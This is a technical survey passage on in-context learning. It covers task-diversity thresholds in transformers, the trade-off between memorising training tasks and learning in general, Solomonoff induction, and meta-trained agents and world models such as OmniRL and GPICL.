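
The threshold depends on the network as well as the tasks. Weight decay penalizes large network weights. As Raventós and colleagues increased it a thousandfold, the threshold fell consistently, but the networks with lower thresholds also predicted less accurately.

A smaller transformer, with half the layers and half the width, had a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, about an eighth of the larger one's. Making the smaller transformer deeper or wider raised its threshold, but widening the larger one made no difference. So adding capacity can make a network less general when the number of training tasks stays the same, presumably because the network can store more of them.

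The threshold rose only moderately with the problem's dimension, from roughly 2¹⁴ tasks for 8 weights to 2¹⁵ for 16 and 2¹⁶ for 32. The number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially with dimension, so a network that relied on a similar training task for every new task would have needed vastly more training tasks.

### Why training can stop short of dMMSE

Wurgaft and colleagues, whose urn experiments showed the same switch, explain it as a trade between fit and complexity. dMMSE fits the training data better, but it needs a stored copy of every training task. Ridge needs one formula, however many tasks there are. They treat training as if it were a Bayesian comparison of the two estimators, with a prior that favours short descriptions:

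log odds of dMMSE over ridge = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower dMMSE's average training loss is than the other estimator's. ΔK is the difference in complexity between the two estimators, which is estimated by compressing the code and data for each one and raising each compressed size to the power β. The constants γ, α and β come from fitting the formula to trained transformers. The predicted output is an average of the two estimators' outputs, weighted by these odds.

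With few tasks, dMMSE takes little space to store and is much more accurate in training, so it dominates early. With many tasks, it takes more space and its advantage in loss shrinks, so it needs far more training to dominate. Across linear regression experiments with different network widths, sequence lengths and dimensions, the formula accounted for 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions on average. The best fits for wider networks had a smaller β, meaning a weaker penalty on complexity, which agrees with the effect of model size that Raventós and colleagues found. These fits cover only sequences from the training tasks, so they don't test how well the formula predicts behaviour on unseen tasks.

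*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* gives a simpler explanation for the same pattern. Turnbull and Simon (2026) replaced the transformer with a kernel machine, which combines a fixed set of functions of its input and fits simple ones before complicated ones. They describe ridge as approximately dMMSE with only its low-degree polynomial terms. The kernel machine learns those terms first, so it generalises before it memorises. With 16 training tasks in five dimensions, its error on new tasks fell and then rose as it received more training data.

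The two-task example shows how this can happen. With x fixed at 1, the dMMSE estimate is an S-shaped function of the label y that flattens out near −1 and +1. Suppose a learner that can only fit straight lines through the origin trains on the same two tasks. The slope with the lowest average error is the average of w × y divided by the average of y², which is 1/1.25, or 0.8. For y = 0.5 the learner predicts 0.40, the same as the ridge estimate. It trained only on the weights +1 and −1, but these have mean 0 and variance 1, like the Gaussian, and the best slope depends on the prior only through its mean and variance.

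Training on many tasks helps because their mean, variance and other simple statistics are close to those of the whole family, so only higher-order statistics distinguish the training tasks from the rest of it. Turnbull and Simon tested this on transformers by removing higher-order statistics from the training tasks while keeping the number of tasks fixed. The transformers then took substantially longer to memorise the tasks. Turnbull and Simon conclude that what matters is how closely the tasks resemble a Gaussian sample, not how many there are.

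A kernel machine can generalise and then memorise without separate circuits for recognising and estimating tasks, so this pattern alone doesn't show that a network switched between two mechanisms. The kernel machine also shows that success on unseen tasks can be easy to achieve when all the tasks are linear.

### Whether the general solution lasts

If ridge is only an underfitted dMMSE, enough training should always end in memorisation. The formula from Wurgaft and colleagues implies the same, because the loss term keeps growing with N as long as dMMSE has any advantage. The threshold would then be the number of tasks at which memorising takes longer than any training run in practice. The formula predicts that this time grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks.

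Raventós and colleagues had argued against this reading. They trained small transformers for up to 2 million steps, four times as long as before, and the threshold stayed where it was. With fewer tasks than the threshold, the transformers' predictions first moved closer to those of ridge regression and then moved away. The time they took to reach the closest point grew roughly as the square root of the number of tasks, up to about a thousand tasks. With more tasks than that, the transformers kept approaching ridge regression until training ended. Raventós and colleagues took this change as a sign that training follows a different course when there are many tasks.

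Wurgaft and colleagues reply that this result measures only the distance to ridge. In their regression runs, transformers trained on many tasks moved closer to both estimators, but approached dMMSE faster. They present this as a refutation, though two of the settings they highlight had 256 and 512 tasks, well below the thresholds in the earlier study. Some of their runs on the urn problem levelled off before fully reaching the memorising predictor, which their theory doesn't predict. Lowering the learning rate during training sometimes removed this plateau.

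Gibson and colleagues found evidence for two thresholds in their Markov chain experiments. With fewer than about 94 training chains, the transformer went straight to memorising. Between 94 and roughly 7,000, it learned the general solution and later lost it. The time until it began to memorise grew ever more steeply as the number of chains approached 7,000. They infer from this that above 7,000 chains, the general solution would last indefinitely.

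The lower threshold depends on which circuit forms first. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the general circuit, this threshold roughly doubled, and when they sped up memorisation by telling the network which chain it was seeing, it rose about tenfold. Their evidence suggests that the upper threshold depends on how many chains the network can store and retrieve. Such a limit would reconcile the two sides of the dispute, since a network can't move towards a solution it lacks the capacity to represent. But the upper threshold is an extrapolation, and no finite training run can confirm that a solution lasts forever.

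Exactly solvable models reproduce some of these results. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, worked out the whole course of training for a one-layer transformer with simplified, linear attention. The model's error on new tasks rises during training when there are few tasks and falls steadily when there are many. The threshold experiment requires adding data while keeping the number of tasks fixed, which isn't possible in their model because each training example has its own task. Turnbull and Simon also point out that linear attention can't represent dMMSE. The rising error is therefore ordinary overfitting, not a move towards task inference.

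Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026), in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, vary the two quantities separately, using labels that are a nonlinear function of the input along one hidden direction. In their calculations, a larger pool of tasks narrows the gap between errors on seen and unseen tasks. For a model with fixed features, the gap narrows partly because the error on seen tasks rises.

### How different the training tasks must be

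The new tasks in these regression experiments come from the same Gaussian as the training tasks, so they are unseen but still in distribution. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* restricts training to one region of the task space and tests outside it. Each task is a weight vector with ten entries and a length of 1, which makes it a point on a sphere. The training tasks come from a cap around one pole. The cap's half-angle sets how different these tasks can be, and at 180° the cap covers the whole sphere.

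When the cap's half-angle was below about 120°, the transformers predicted well inside the cap and worse outside it. Above 120°, they did about equally well everywhere, even next to the opposite pole. Adding noise to the labels moved the transition to about 135°.

A 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere in ten dimensions, which makes the result look less impressive. But the transition stayed near 120° in three dimensions, where the same cap covers only 75%, so the covered share alone can't explain it. Adding layers to the transformer didn't move the transition either, although extra layers had raised the task-diversity threshold in Raventós and colleagues' small transformers.

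The study then varied both the number of tasks and the size of the cap, training 480 models. Transformers trained on few tasks spread over a wide cap failed even on new tasks inside it. Those trained on many tasks from a narrow cap solved new tasks inside the cap but not outside it. Only training on many tasks from a wide cap led to good predictions over the whole sphere. The number of training tasks is therefore an incomplete measure of task diversity.

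*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) reaches a compatible result using a different measure of diversity, based on the low-dimensional subspaces that tasks come from. It shows that diverse training can let a model succeed in regions where the training distribution has zero density. Diversity also speeds up training, because the network first learns what the tasks have in common and then learns their differences much faster.

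All the tasks on the sphere are linear. The study of spherical caps cites earlier work in which transformers failed when the input distribution changed, and largely failed when the new task involved a different kind of function. They also failed on linear tasks whose weight vectors were perpendicular to all those in training. The rule that transformers learn from a wide cap therefore generalizes over the sphere, which is much narrower than general learning.

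### What "non-Bayesian" means here

Raventós and colleagues call the transformer above the threshold non-Bayesian. Ridge regression is itself Bayesian, though. If a single weight w has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, the logarithm of its posterior is, up to a constant,

−w²/2 − Σ_j (y_j − w x_j)² / 2σ²

The posterior is largest at w = Σ x_j y_j / (Σ x_j² + σ²), the ridge estimate. Since the posterior is also Gaussian, its peak is its average, so ridge gives exactly the Bayesian average over weights. In the example with two training weights, 0.96 and 0.40 are both correct Bayesian answers under different priors.

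The body of the paper makes a more careful claim than its title, that the transformer is non-Bayesian with respect to the distribution of its training tasks. It behaves as if it had a wider prior than that distribution. This wider prior isn't always Gaussian. When Raventós and colleagues drew the training tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, transformers trained on enough tasks learned the optimal estimator for that distribution, so they had learned its shape from a finite sample of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues similarly argue that researchers should ask under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian, not just whether it is.

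Ridge regression therefore fits both accounts, as counting heads and tails did for coins. It is both a general method for estimating linear relationships and exact task inference over every possible weight vector. The two accounts differ only when the relationship isn't linear. If the label depended on the square of the input, ridge regression would still fit the best straight line, and more data wouldn't correct the error.

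### A prior over all programs

A wider prior could include curves and repeating patterns. The widest prior that theorists commonly consider, proposed by Ray Solomonoff in 1964, covers everything a computer program can generate. It gives a program ℓ bits long a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. Prediction then follows Bayes' rule, discarding programs whose output contradicts the data and averaging the predictions of the rest by weight.

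The broad agent never learned to predict the slot machine that pays on every second pull, but Solomonoff's predictor soon predicts each payout. A very short program generates the pattern, and the predictor gives that program substantial weight from the start. If the shortest program that generates an endless stream of data is N bits long, the predictor makes fewer than N errors before it predicts the rest of the stream perfectly.

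In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) showed how meta-training could lead a network to Solomonoff's predictor. They generated random programs, ran them on a universal Turing machine (a simple computer that can run any program), and trained the network to predict the output. Each program is a task. By the same argument as for coins and slot machines, the predictor with the lowest log loss is the posterior-weighted average over programs. With no limits on program length, running time, data or the network's capacity, this average is Solomonoff's predictor.

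In that limit, task inference and general learning coincide. The agent only infers which training task it faces, but the training tasks include every computable task, so no computable task is out of distribution. Its performance keeps improving on any of them, as the general learning account requires. Whether a real agent infers tasks or learns in general therefore depends partly on how wide its prior is. Gibson and colleagues traced circuits showing that the mechanism can differ too, but this difference alone doesn't determine how many kinds of task the agent can learn.

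No real network reaches this limit. Solomonoff's predictor is uncomputable, and Grau-Moya and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume sufficient capacity and perfect training. In their experiments, programs used a language with seven instructions, ran for at most 1,000 steps and produced at most 256 symbols. Transformers trained on this output were slightly more accurate on 15 algorithmic tasks that were not in their training, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

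The limit also hides how much a small imperfection can matter. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a network whose total log loss is within η bits of the ideal predictor's. In a task with prior probability w, they show that its total squared prediction error is at most about

log(1/w) + η/w

The first term is the limit for an exact Bayesian predictor, and the second comes from imperfect training. For a task that needs a 20-bit program, w is roughly one in a million, so the first term is 20. With η at only 0.01 bits, the second is about 10,500. Li and Teng prove that errors of this order can occur. For example, a network could guess at random for a long stretch after a very rare opening. This would hardly affect its average loss but would ruin its predictions in the one task that always starts that way.

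The extra error is only of order η when averaged over tasks drawn from the prior. High average scores on the training distribution are therefore weak evidence of good performance on rare tasks, such as the one-in-100,000 coin. When the test distribution differs from the training distribution, Li and Teng bound the average error by a term of order log C + Cη, where C is the ratio from the regret bound for the decision-pretrained transformer. More training on a rare family of tasks lowers C, so they see their result as support for generating synthetic data where important tasks are scarce.

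## Agents trained on randomly generated decision problems

Random programs give a network a very wide range of sequences to predict, but they involve no actions or rewards. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to reinforcement learning in *OmniRL*. They trained one network on several hundred thousand randomly generated decision problems, then tested it with frozen weights on problems that the generator had not produced. They also ran a task-diversity experiment like the one for linear regression, varying the number of training tasks while keeping the amount of data fixed.

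### Tasks made from random tables

Two tables are enough to define a decision problem with a limited number of states and actions. One gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the other gives the average reward for that step. Filling both with random numbers could in principle produce any such problem, but Wang, Shao and colleagues found that most problems made this way were trivial. Their generator, AnyMDP, therefore builds the tables in four steps.

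1. It places each state at a random point in a space of two to seven dimensions and gives each action a random displacement in that space.
2. It makes each action tend to move the agent by that displacement. If e_s is the position of state s and e_a the displacement of action a, then P(s′ | s, a) ∝ exp(−‖e_s + e_a − e_s′‖² / σ²). The likeliest next states are those closest to the point e_s + e_a.
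3. It chooses starting states, goals and pitfalls. The average reward for a step combines a bonus for reaching a goal, or a penalty for a pitfall, with random amounts that depend on the states and the action.
4. It rejects tasks that are too easy. For example, some states must lie many steps apart, and a short-sighted agent must value the actions differently from a far-sighted one.

Q-learning could not effectively solve most of the 32-state tasks within 64,000 steps, even with carefully tuned settings.

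*Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds*, the later version of the paper, from NeurIPS 2025, describes the generator as having relatively low structural bias. In all the tasks, though, an action shifts the agent by roughly the same amount wherever it is. A network can learn to expect this, so its prior may be very wide without covering every possible table.

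### Training on optimal actions

Because the generator has both tables, a standard algorithm called value iteration can find the optimal action in every state with little computation. The network learns to predict these actions, as a decision-pretrained transformer does. The recorded histories come from a mixture of policies: experts that look different distances ahead, an algorithm that estimates the tables and plans with them, Q-learning, random policies, and blends of these with random noise.

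Wang, Shao and colleagues tagged each recorded action with the kind of policy that chose it, to make the network less likely to mistake its own guesses for an expert's choices. In training, they replaced about 15% of the tags with "unknown", which is the tag the agent's own actions carry at test time.

They compared the network with Algorithm Distillation, a decision-pretrained transformer and other methods on 32 unseen tasks with 16 states. Each agent started with an empty record, a record of imperfect play or a record of expert play. Only the network with tags did well from all three starting points within 200 episodes. Without tags, the same network did noticeably worse from each starting point.

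The final model trained on 584,000 tasks with between 16 and 128 states, totaling about 16 billion steps. Some recordings were more than a million steps long, which is impractical for an ordinary transformer. The researchers therefore used a network that compresses its history into a memory of fixed size. On 64-state tasks, a transformer adapted for long sequences predicted better during the first 2,000 steps, but the network with compressed memory predicted far better after 20,000.

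### The same amount of data from 100 to 128,000 tasks

For the diversity experiment, Wang, Shao and colleagues trained each network on 128,000 recordings drawn from 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 128,000 tasks, so the number of recordings per task ranged from 1,280 down to one. All the tasks had 16 states and five actions. Throughout training, the researchers measured how well each network predicted optimal actions at every point in 256 new recordings, some from tasks in the training set and some from newly generated tasks.

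With 100 tasks, the network adapted very quickly to tasks it had seen but failed to generalise to new ones. Wang, Shao and colleagues call this task identification, their term for task inference. With 1,000 tasks, the network began to adapt to unseen tasks after about 10,000 training iterations but soon lost this ability as training continued. This decline was smaller with more tasks. With enough tasks, the network needed a longer record to adapt, but it could also adapt to unseen tasks.

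The general learning account predicts this slower adaptation, because an agent facing a new 16-state task has to learn the effects of 80 combinations of state and action. A recording of 8,000 steps, the length used in the first stage of OmniRL's training, contains about 100 examples of each combination on average, so a single recording can hold enough information to learn a task from scratch.

The experiment measured predictions on recorded histories, not rewards earned by an agent that chose its own actions. If the test recordings included tagged expert actions, as the training recordings did, a network could also improve its predictions by copying the expert. Another of the paper's comparisons suggests that such copying could matter. On recordings from the full mixture of policies, the average loss was 0.077 with tags and 0.250 without. Copying a tagged expert also works on unseen tasks,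 but it is a more limited skill than learning from rewards.

### Ability that fades during training

The result with 1,000 tasks is an example of what Singh and colleagues earlier called the transience of in-context learning. The general solution also disappeared in the Markov chain experiments of Gibson and colleagues when the number of training chains was in a middle range.

Wang, Shao and colleagues compare this fading to overfitting but consider the two fundamentally different, because more data usually cures overfitting, whereas curing fading requires more tasks. But if each task counts as one data point, a network trained on 1,000 tasks has a sample of 1,000, however many recordings of those tasks are added, and fading is ordinary overfitting to that sample. Extra data likewise led to memorisation in linear regression below the task-diversity threshold.

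A network's general ability can fade during training, which complicates any test of a finished agent. A network that only recognises its training tasks may have had a more general ability earlier, and one that still generalises might lose that ability with further training. Wang, Shao and colleagues normally kept the version of a network that did best on their validation tasks, so they were less likely to test a network after its general ability had faded.

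### Whether existing benchmarks measure task inference

Wang, Shao and colleagues infer from the diversity experiment that much existing meta-learning benchmarking measures task identification. They reason that even simple 16-state tasks required more than 1,000 training tasks, and that more complex tasks probably require many more. They offer this as a reasonable assumption and did not test it on the benchmarks.

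Many benchmarks use few tasks. *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* (2025) used 45 training tasks and five test tasks in each of its simulated robot domains. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) criticise the field in *XLand-100B* for relying on simple environments and small datasets. They released learning histories for nearly 30,000 tasks.

However, the number of tasks a network needs depends on how those tasks differ. A 16-state problem with five actions has 16 × 5 × 16 = 1,280 transition probabilities, while the only unknown in the Dark Room is the location of the goal square. Decision-pretrained transformers solved held-out Dark Room goals after training on 80 others. Many benchmarks also vary just one feature of a single task, such as a robot's target speed. A few dozen tasks might be enough for a network to learn a rule that works at every speed.

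The inference is more convincing as a criticism of the tests. Sam Marks's objection to the Dark Room also applies to held-out tasks that differ from the training tasks only in a target speed or a goal position. The unseen tasks in the diversity experiment are similarly limited because they come from the same generator as the training tasks.

### From random tables to Gymnasium

Wang, Shao and colleagues tested the final OmniRL model, without changing its weights, on several tasks from outside the generator. These came from Gymnasium, a standard collection of reinforcement learning environments. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid of 16 squares without falling into holes, and receives only the number of its current square and the reward. OmniRL reached the goal in 100% of attempts on ordinary ice. On slippery ice, where a move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time, it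 succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 75% for the optimal policy. Random actions succeeded less than 2% of the time in both versions. A March 2025 version of the language model DeepSeek-R1, given the same information, also succeeded less than 2% of the time in both, even after 500 episodes.

OmniRL also performed well at walking along a cliff edge and in a game where two copies of the network had to cooperate. The copies started out identical but began to behave differently as their records diverged. When they started with a demonstration in their records, they followed it for a few episodes, got worse as their own actions accumulated, and then improved again. Wang, Shao and colleagues suggest that the network switches from imitation to reinforcement learning, and they treat the drop in performance between the two as an unsolved problem.

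In the pendulum task, the agent has to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. OmniRL managed this with gravity set to 1 and 5, but at the normal value of 9.8 it did not reach a satisfactory score within 200 episodes. It did particularly badly when it started with a record of imperfect play. Wang, Shao and colleagues suspect that random exploration rarely succeeds. At normal gravity the motor is too weak to push the pendulum straight up, so the agent has to build momentum by swinging it back and forth.

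For all of these tests, the researchers had to convert the environment into a form OmniRL could use. The network accepts at most 128 states and five actions, so they divided the pendulum's continuous motion into 12 positions and five velocities, or 60 states. This hides information, because two pendulums assigned to the same state can move to different states after the same push. In the generated tasks, by contrast, the agent always saw its exact state.

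The researchers also changed the rewards to match the range in training, and they report that suitable reward shaping was important for OmniRL to work. On ordinary ice, for example, they gave 1 for the goal, −1 for a hole and −0.05 for every other step. For the pendulum they used

new reward = max( old reward / 30 + 0.1, −0.1 )

Every old reward below −6 therefore becomes −0.1, and the agent can't tell bad positions from worse ones. This may have made exploration harder.

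After conversion, FrozenLake is close to the generated tasks. It has 16 states, a goal, pitfalls, and actions that shift the agent by a fixed amount in two dimensions. The network had never trained on a regular grid, so its success is better evidence of breadth than success on held-out Dark Room goals. Still, the network adapted to a task that the generator could nearly have produced. The pendulum is further from the generator's tasks because the effect of a push depends on how the pendulum is already moving, and transfer to it was less reliable.

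### Recognising an environment and learning it

Wang also led *Context and Diversity Matter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which applies the distinction between the two accounts to world models, networks that predict what an agent will observe next. A world model chooses no actions, so researchers can study how it learns about an environment separately from how it explores. The paper describes two ways such a network could improve as its record grows.

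In environment recognition, the network stores a separate model of every training environment in its weights. It uses the record x only to work out which environment it is in:

p_ER(o | q, x) = Σ_e P(e | q, x) p_e(o | q)

Here q is the current situation, including the action just chosen, o is the next observation, and p_e is the stored model of environment e. This is again the posterior-weighted average, so environment recognition is the same as task inference.

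In environment learning, the network makes no estimate of which environment it is in and predicts directly from the record:

p_EL(o | q, x) = P(q, o | x) / P(q | x)

If there are only a few possible situations, this amounts to counting. For example, if the agent has been in situation q ten times and observation o followed seven times, the predicted probability of o is 0.7.

### The two error bounds

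Wang, Chen and colleagues derive an upper limit on the error of each method in a new environment. They measure error by total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It ranges from 0 to 1. Write p₀ for the true probabilities in the new environment, N for the number of training environments and T for the length of the record. For recognition,

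TV(p_ER, p₀) ≤ min[ α(N − 1) / (3√T), D ] + min_e TV(p_e, p₀)

where D is the largest distance between any two training environments. The number α is large when two environments are nearly identical but differ greatly in a few places. For learning, with probability at least 1 − δ,

TV(p_EL, p₀) ≤ √( 2 |O| |S| |A| log(4|O|/δ) ) / √T

where |O|, |S| and |A| are the numbers of possible observations, states and actions. Both results assume that these numbers are finite, that the network estimates the current state perfectly, and that the record covers all combinations of state and action evenly. The learning bound also requires T to exceed 4|S|²|A|² log(4|S||A|/δ).

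The part of the recognition bound that contains √T comes from choosing the wrong stored environment. Very different environments are easy to tell apart, and confusing similar ones does little harm. The harm is greatest for environments that differ moderately, where it shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The last term, the distance from the new environment to the closest stored one, doesn't depend on T, so a longer record can't reduce it.

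The learning bound has no such term. Its error comes from estimating probabilities from a limited number of examples. T steps spread over |S| × |A| state-action combinations give about T/(|S||A|) examples of each, and the error shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of that number, so environments with more states or actions need longer records to reach the same accuracy.

When the narrow agent faces a slot machine that pays at a rate of 0.6, its closest stored rate is 0.9. The last term of the recognition bound is therefore 0.3, the same as the lasting error found earlier. With one state, one action, two outcomes and δ = 0.05, the learning bound is about 4.5/√T, which falls below 0.3 after 226 pulls.

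The learning bound is much less informative for larger problems. For 16 states and five actions, it requires a record of more than 224,000 steps, and even then guarantees only an error below about 0.29. OmniRL trained on tasks of this size with records of 8,000 steps. The bound is useful for showing how the error scales with complexity, but it greatly overstates how much data a good learner needs.

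### When training should favour learning

Wang, Chen and colleagues assume that training favours whichever method has the lower error on the training environments. The last term of the recognition bound is close to zero on those environments, because the closest stored environment is the right one. They cannot calculate the errors, so they compare the bounds. The recognition bound grows with N and the learning bound grows with complexity, so they expect many simple environments to favour learning. If the environments are almost identical, D is close to zero, and the network gains little from using its record.

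The dependence on N is much weaker for an exact Bayesian. Its total extra log loss on a training environment is at most log N if all N are equally likely at the start. With 8,000 environments, this limits the root-mean-square error over T steps to about 2.1/√T, whereas the recognition bound allows more than 2,600/√T. Recognising one environment among thousands is therefore much faster than the recognition bound suggests. It is more likely that training on many environments favours learning because they are hard to store in the weights. Wurgaft and colleagues give a similar explanation for linear regression.

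Wang, Chen and colleagues hypothesize that storage also explains fading, and their first experiment provides some support for this. In their account, the stored models are inaccurate early in training, so predicting from the record works better. As the stored models improve, recognition becomes more accurate on the training environments and can replace the more general method.

### Cart-poles with random physics

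A cart-pole is a cart that moves along a track to balance a pole hinged on top. Wang, Chen and colleagues varied gravity, the masses of the cart and the pole, and the length of the pole. They defined a narrow range of these values around the standard ones and a wide range beyond it. They trained world models on one environment, four or 16 environments from both ranges, 8,000 from the narrow range, or 8,000 from both. Each model trained on 25.6 million steps, in recordings of 200 steps.

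The model trained on one cart-pole did not learn to use its record. The model trained on four predicted those four well and new ones much worse, as expected if it was recognizing the cart-poles from training. The model trained on 16 cart-poles from both ranges did about as well as the one trained on 8,000 from the narrow range, and both did much worse than the one trained on 8,000 from both ranges. Both the number and the spread of the training tasks mattered, as in the regression experiments with spherical caps. The model with the broadest training needed a longer record and overtook the model trained on four cart-poles only after about ten steps.

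The researchers also tested a copy of the four-environment model from early in training. It predicted the training cart-poles less accurately than the finished model but generalised to new ones considerably better. OmniRL showed the same loss of generalisation as training continued with 1,000 tasks, in a different kind of problem.

To test for recognition more directly, they took 130 unseen cart-poles and found the training environment whose true physics best predicted each one. They compared the error of that prediction, which is the last term of the recognition bound, with the world models' errors after more than 100 steps of context. For the model trained on four environments, the highest errors were close to the error of the best match. As the number of training environments grew, the highest errors fell further below it. A network that only selects its closest stored environment cannot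 beat the best match, so the models with more training environments must have been doing something else.

The cart-pole agents were probably not counting either, because a cart-pole's position and speed are continuous, so exact situations hardly ever repeat, and ten steps are far too few to build a table. The network more likely learned how cart-poles work in general and used the record to estimate the four changing quantities. This would be inference over a continuous range of cart-poles, including many that never appeared in training. Like ridge regression, it fits both accounts, and the two formulas for recognition and learning do not cover it.

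### Mazes seen through a camera

Wang, Chen and colleagues then trained world models to predict the next camera image in randomly generated mazes. The mazes varied in layout, size, wall textures and objects, and the agent's camera varied in height and field of view. Each of the four training datasets contained 320 million frames, taken from either 32,000 or 128 mazes in recordings of either 10,000 or 100 frames.

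The table gives prediction accuracy in decibels after 10 and 10,000 frames of context. Higher numbers are better, and an increase of three decibels roughly halves the squared error.

| Training data | Seen mazes, 10 frames | Seen mazes, 10,000 frames | Unseen mazes, 10 frames | Unseen mazes, 10,000 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 mazes, long recordings | 20.97 | 25.05 | 21.24 | 24.65 |
| 128 mazes, long recordings | 20.86 | 26.00 | 19.43 | 21.52 |
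| 32,000 mazes, short recordings | 19.28 | 20.48 | 19.24 | 20.31 |
| 128 mazes, short recordings | 20.39 | 21.77 | 18.63 | 19.63 |

With long recordings, training on 128 mazes gave the best predictions in those mazes but much worse predictions in new ones. Training on 32,000 mazes gave nearly equal results in training mazes and new mazes. A long context helped less when the recordings were short, even with 32,000 training mazes.

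The split between recognition and learning isn't complete, however. The model trained on long recordings of 128 mazes improved by about two decibels in unseen mazes, so it was learning something about them from its record. It also had no advantage after ten frames in the mazes it had trained on, although recognition should be fast. Its accuracy there kept rising, from 23.32 decibels after 100 frames to 25.65 after 1,000. A few images of one corridor may not be enough to identify a maze.

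Wang, Chen and colleagues also shuffled 20% or 50% of the images in the record. This harmed the model trained on 32,000 mazes more than the one trained on 128, and they interpret the difference as a sign that the model trained on more mazes relied more on its record and less on its weights. A model that benefits more from an intact record is also harmed more when part of it is wrong, so the test shows greater reliance on the record but doesn't identify how the network uses it.

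The effect of diversity appears in more than one network design. After training on 32,000 mazes, Dreamer, an existing world model with a recurrent memory, improved from 16.81 to 22.12 decibels in unseen mazes as its context grew from one frame to 10,000. After training on only 128 mazes, it got slightly worse as its context grew, falling from 14.26 to 13.50 decibels.

Training on many mazes also helped the models in simulated houses. The researchers trained their models further on a small set of recordings from 5,000 houses and tested them in new houses. After 1,000 frames of context, the model first trained on 32,000 mazes reached 21.89 decibels, compared with 20.94 for the one first trained on 128 mazes and 19.74 for one with no maze training. After 10,000 frames, the scores were 22.04, 16.46 and 19.81, respectively. Unlike OmniRL's tests in Gymnasium, this transfer involved changing the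 weights, so it shows that diverse mazes are a good starting point for learning about houses, but not whether the maze model could have adapted to a house from context alone.

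## Random projections as a source of new tasks, from image labels to robot control

OmniRL's designers had to invent every task. An easier way to get many tasks is to apply random projections to an existing one. *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, by Louis Kirsch and three colleagues, used this method to turn a single set of labelled images into as many as 16 million tasks. With enough of these tasks, a transformer learned to classify images from examples, including kinds of image it had never trained on. Kirsch and others later applied the method to simulated robots, with weaker results.

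### Disguising a set of images

The main dataset was MNIST, which contains small images of handwritten digits labelled 0 to 9. To make a task, the researchers drew a random matrix A and a random reshuffling ρ of the ten labels, and applied both to every example:

(x, y) → (A x, ρ(y))

Here x is the list of an image's pixel values and y is its label. Multiplying x by A replaces each pixel with a random weighted sum of all the pixels, so the image looks like noise. The transformed images of 3s might have the label 7 in one task and the label 0 in another.

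The tasks are still learnable because a random matrix of this kind roughly preserves distances. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and at that size the squared distance between two images typically changes by only about 5%. Two similar images of a 3 therefore remain similar after the projection.

The transformer, called GPICL for "general-purpose in-context learner", reads a sequence of disguised images from one task. It predicts the label of each image and then receives the correct label along with the next image. Training lowers the log loss at every position in the sequence. At test time, the researchers freeze the weights and use images they held back from training.

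### Three phases

The researchers measured how much the transformer learned within a sequence by subtracting its accuracy on the first image from its accuracy on the last. They did this for the training tasks, for new tasks made from the same digits, and for tasks made from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. As the number of training tasks grew, the results went through three phases.

| Phase | Training tasks | New disguises of digits | Disguised clothing |
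|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |
| Task identification | Improvement | No improvement | No improvement |
| General learning | Improvement | Improvement | Improvement |

With few training tasks, the transformer labelled images from those tasks correctly from the start, so examples did not improve its accuracy. A single projected image is presumably enough to identify which of a few matrices produced it. With more tasks, the transformer needed several examples to identify the task, and its accuracy rose within the sequence, but only on tasks it had trained on. This is task inference with a prior that covers only the training set. With still more tasks, accuracy also rose within the sequence on images projected with new matrices and on images of clothing.

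Accuracy on the last image of a training task can't distinguish the three phases, because a network can do well there in any of them. Accuracy on the first image helps, because a general learner facing a new task has to start near 10%, since the first image doesn't show how the task shuffles the labels.

The transformer reached the third phase only if it was large enough and trained on at least 2¹³ (8,192) tasks. This threshold is slightly lower than the one in linear regression, but it was measured at the end of training, so longer training on 8,192 tasks might still have led to memorisation.

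For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary classifier that saw one disguised image at a time, without any examples. The number of tasks it could fit grew in proportion to its size, as if it had to store each one, and it never generalised to new tasks. In the doctoral thesis *Automating AI Research*, Kirsch (2025) extended the transformer's test to KMNIST, a set of Japanese characters, and again found that performance on unseen tasks improved in the third phase.

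### From digits to clothing

The researchers compared GPICL with four other methods on disguised MNIST digits and on several datasets that none of them had trained on. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way to train a network, started afresh on each task and updated the weights after every example. MAML did the same from starting weights learned on the disguised digits. The third method was an LSTM trained the same way as GPICL. The fourth, VSML, is an earlier design by Kirsch and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who built in some generality by reusing the same small set of weights throughout the network.

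The table gives accuracy on the hundredth image after 99 labelled examples. Guessing would score about 10%.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST | CIFAR-10 (photographs) | SVHN (house numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPICL | 73.7% | 62.2% | 53.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% |
| SGD | 70.3% | 50.8% | 37.9% | 14.8% | 10.2% |
| MAML | 53.7% | 48.4% | 36.3% | 17.4% | 11.3% |
| LSTM | 25.4% | 28.1% | 18.1% | 12.1% | 11.1% |
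| VSML | 79.0% | 68.5% | 54.7% | 24.1% | 17.5% |

GPICL did as well on clothing after training on digits as after training on clothing. It transferred less completely from clothing to digits.

Each figure is based on at most 768 predictions, so GPICL's three-point lead over SGD on MNIST could be due to chance. Its leads of 11 points on Fashion-MNIST and 15 on KMNIST are probably real. However, SGD was run through the examples only once, whereas engineers normally make many passes over such a small dataset. The comparison shows that GPICL learns quickly from a single pass, but not that it would beat a well-tuned classifier.

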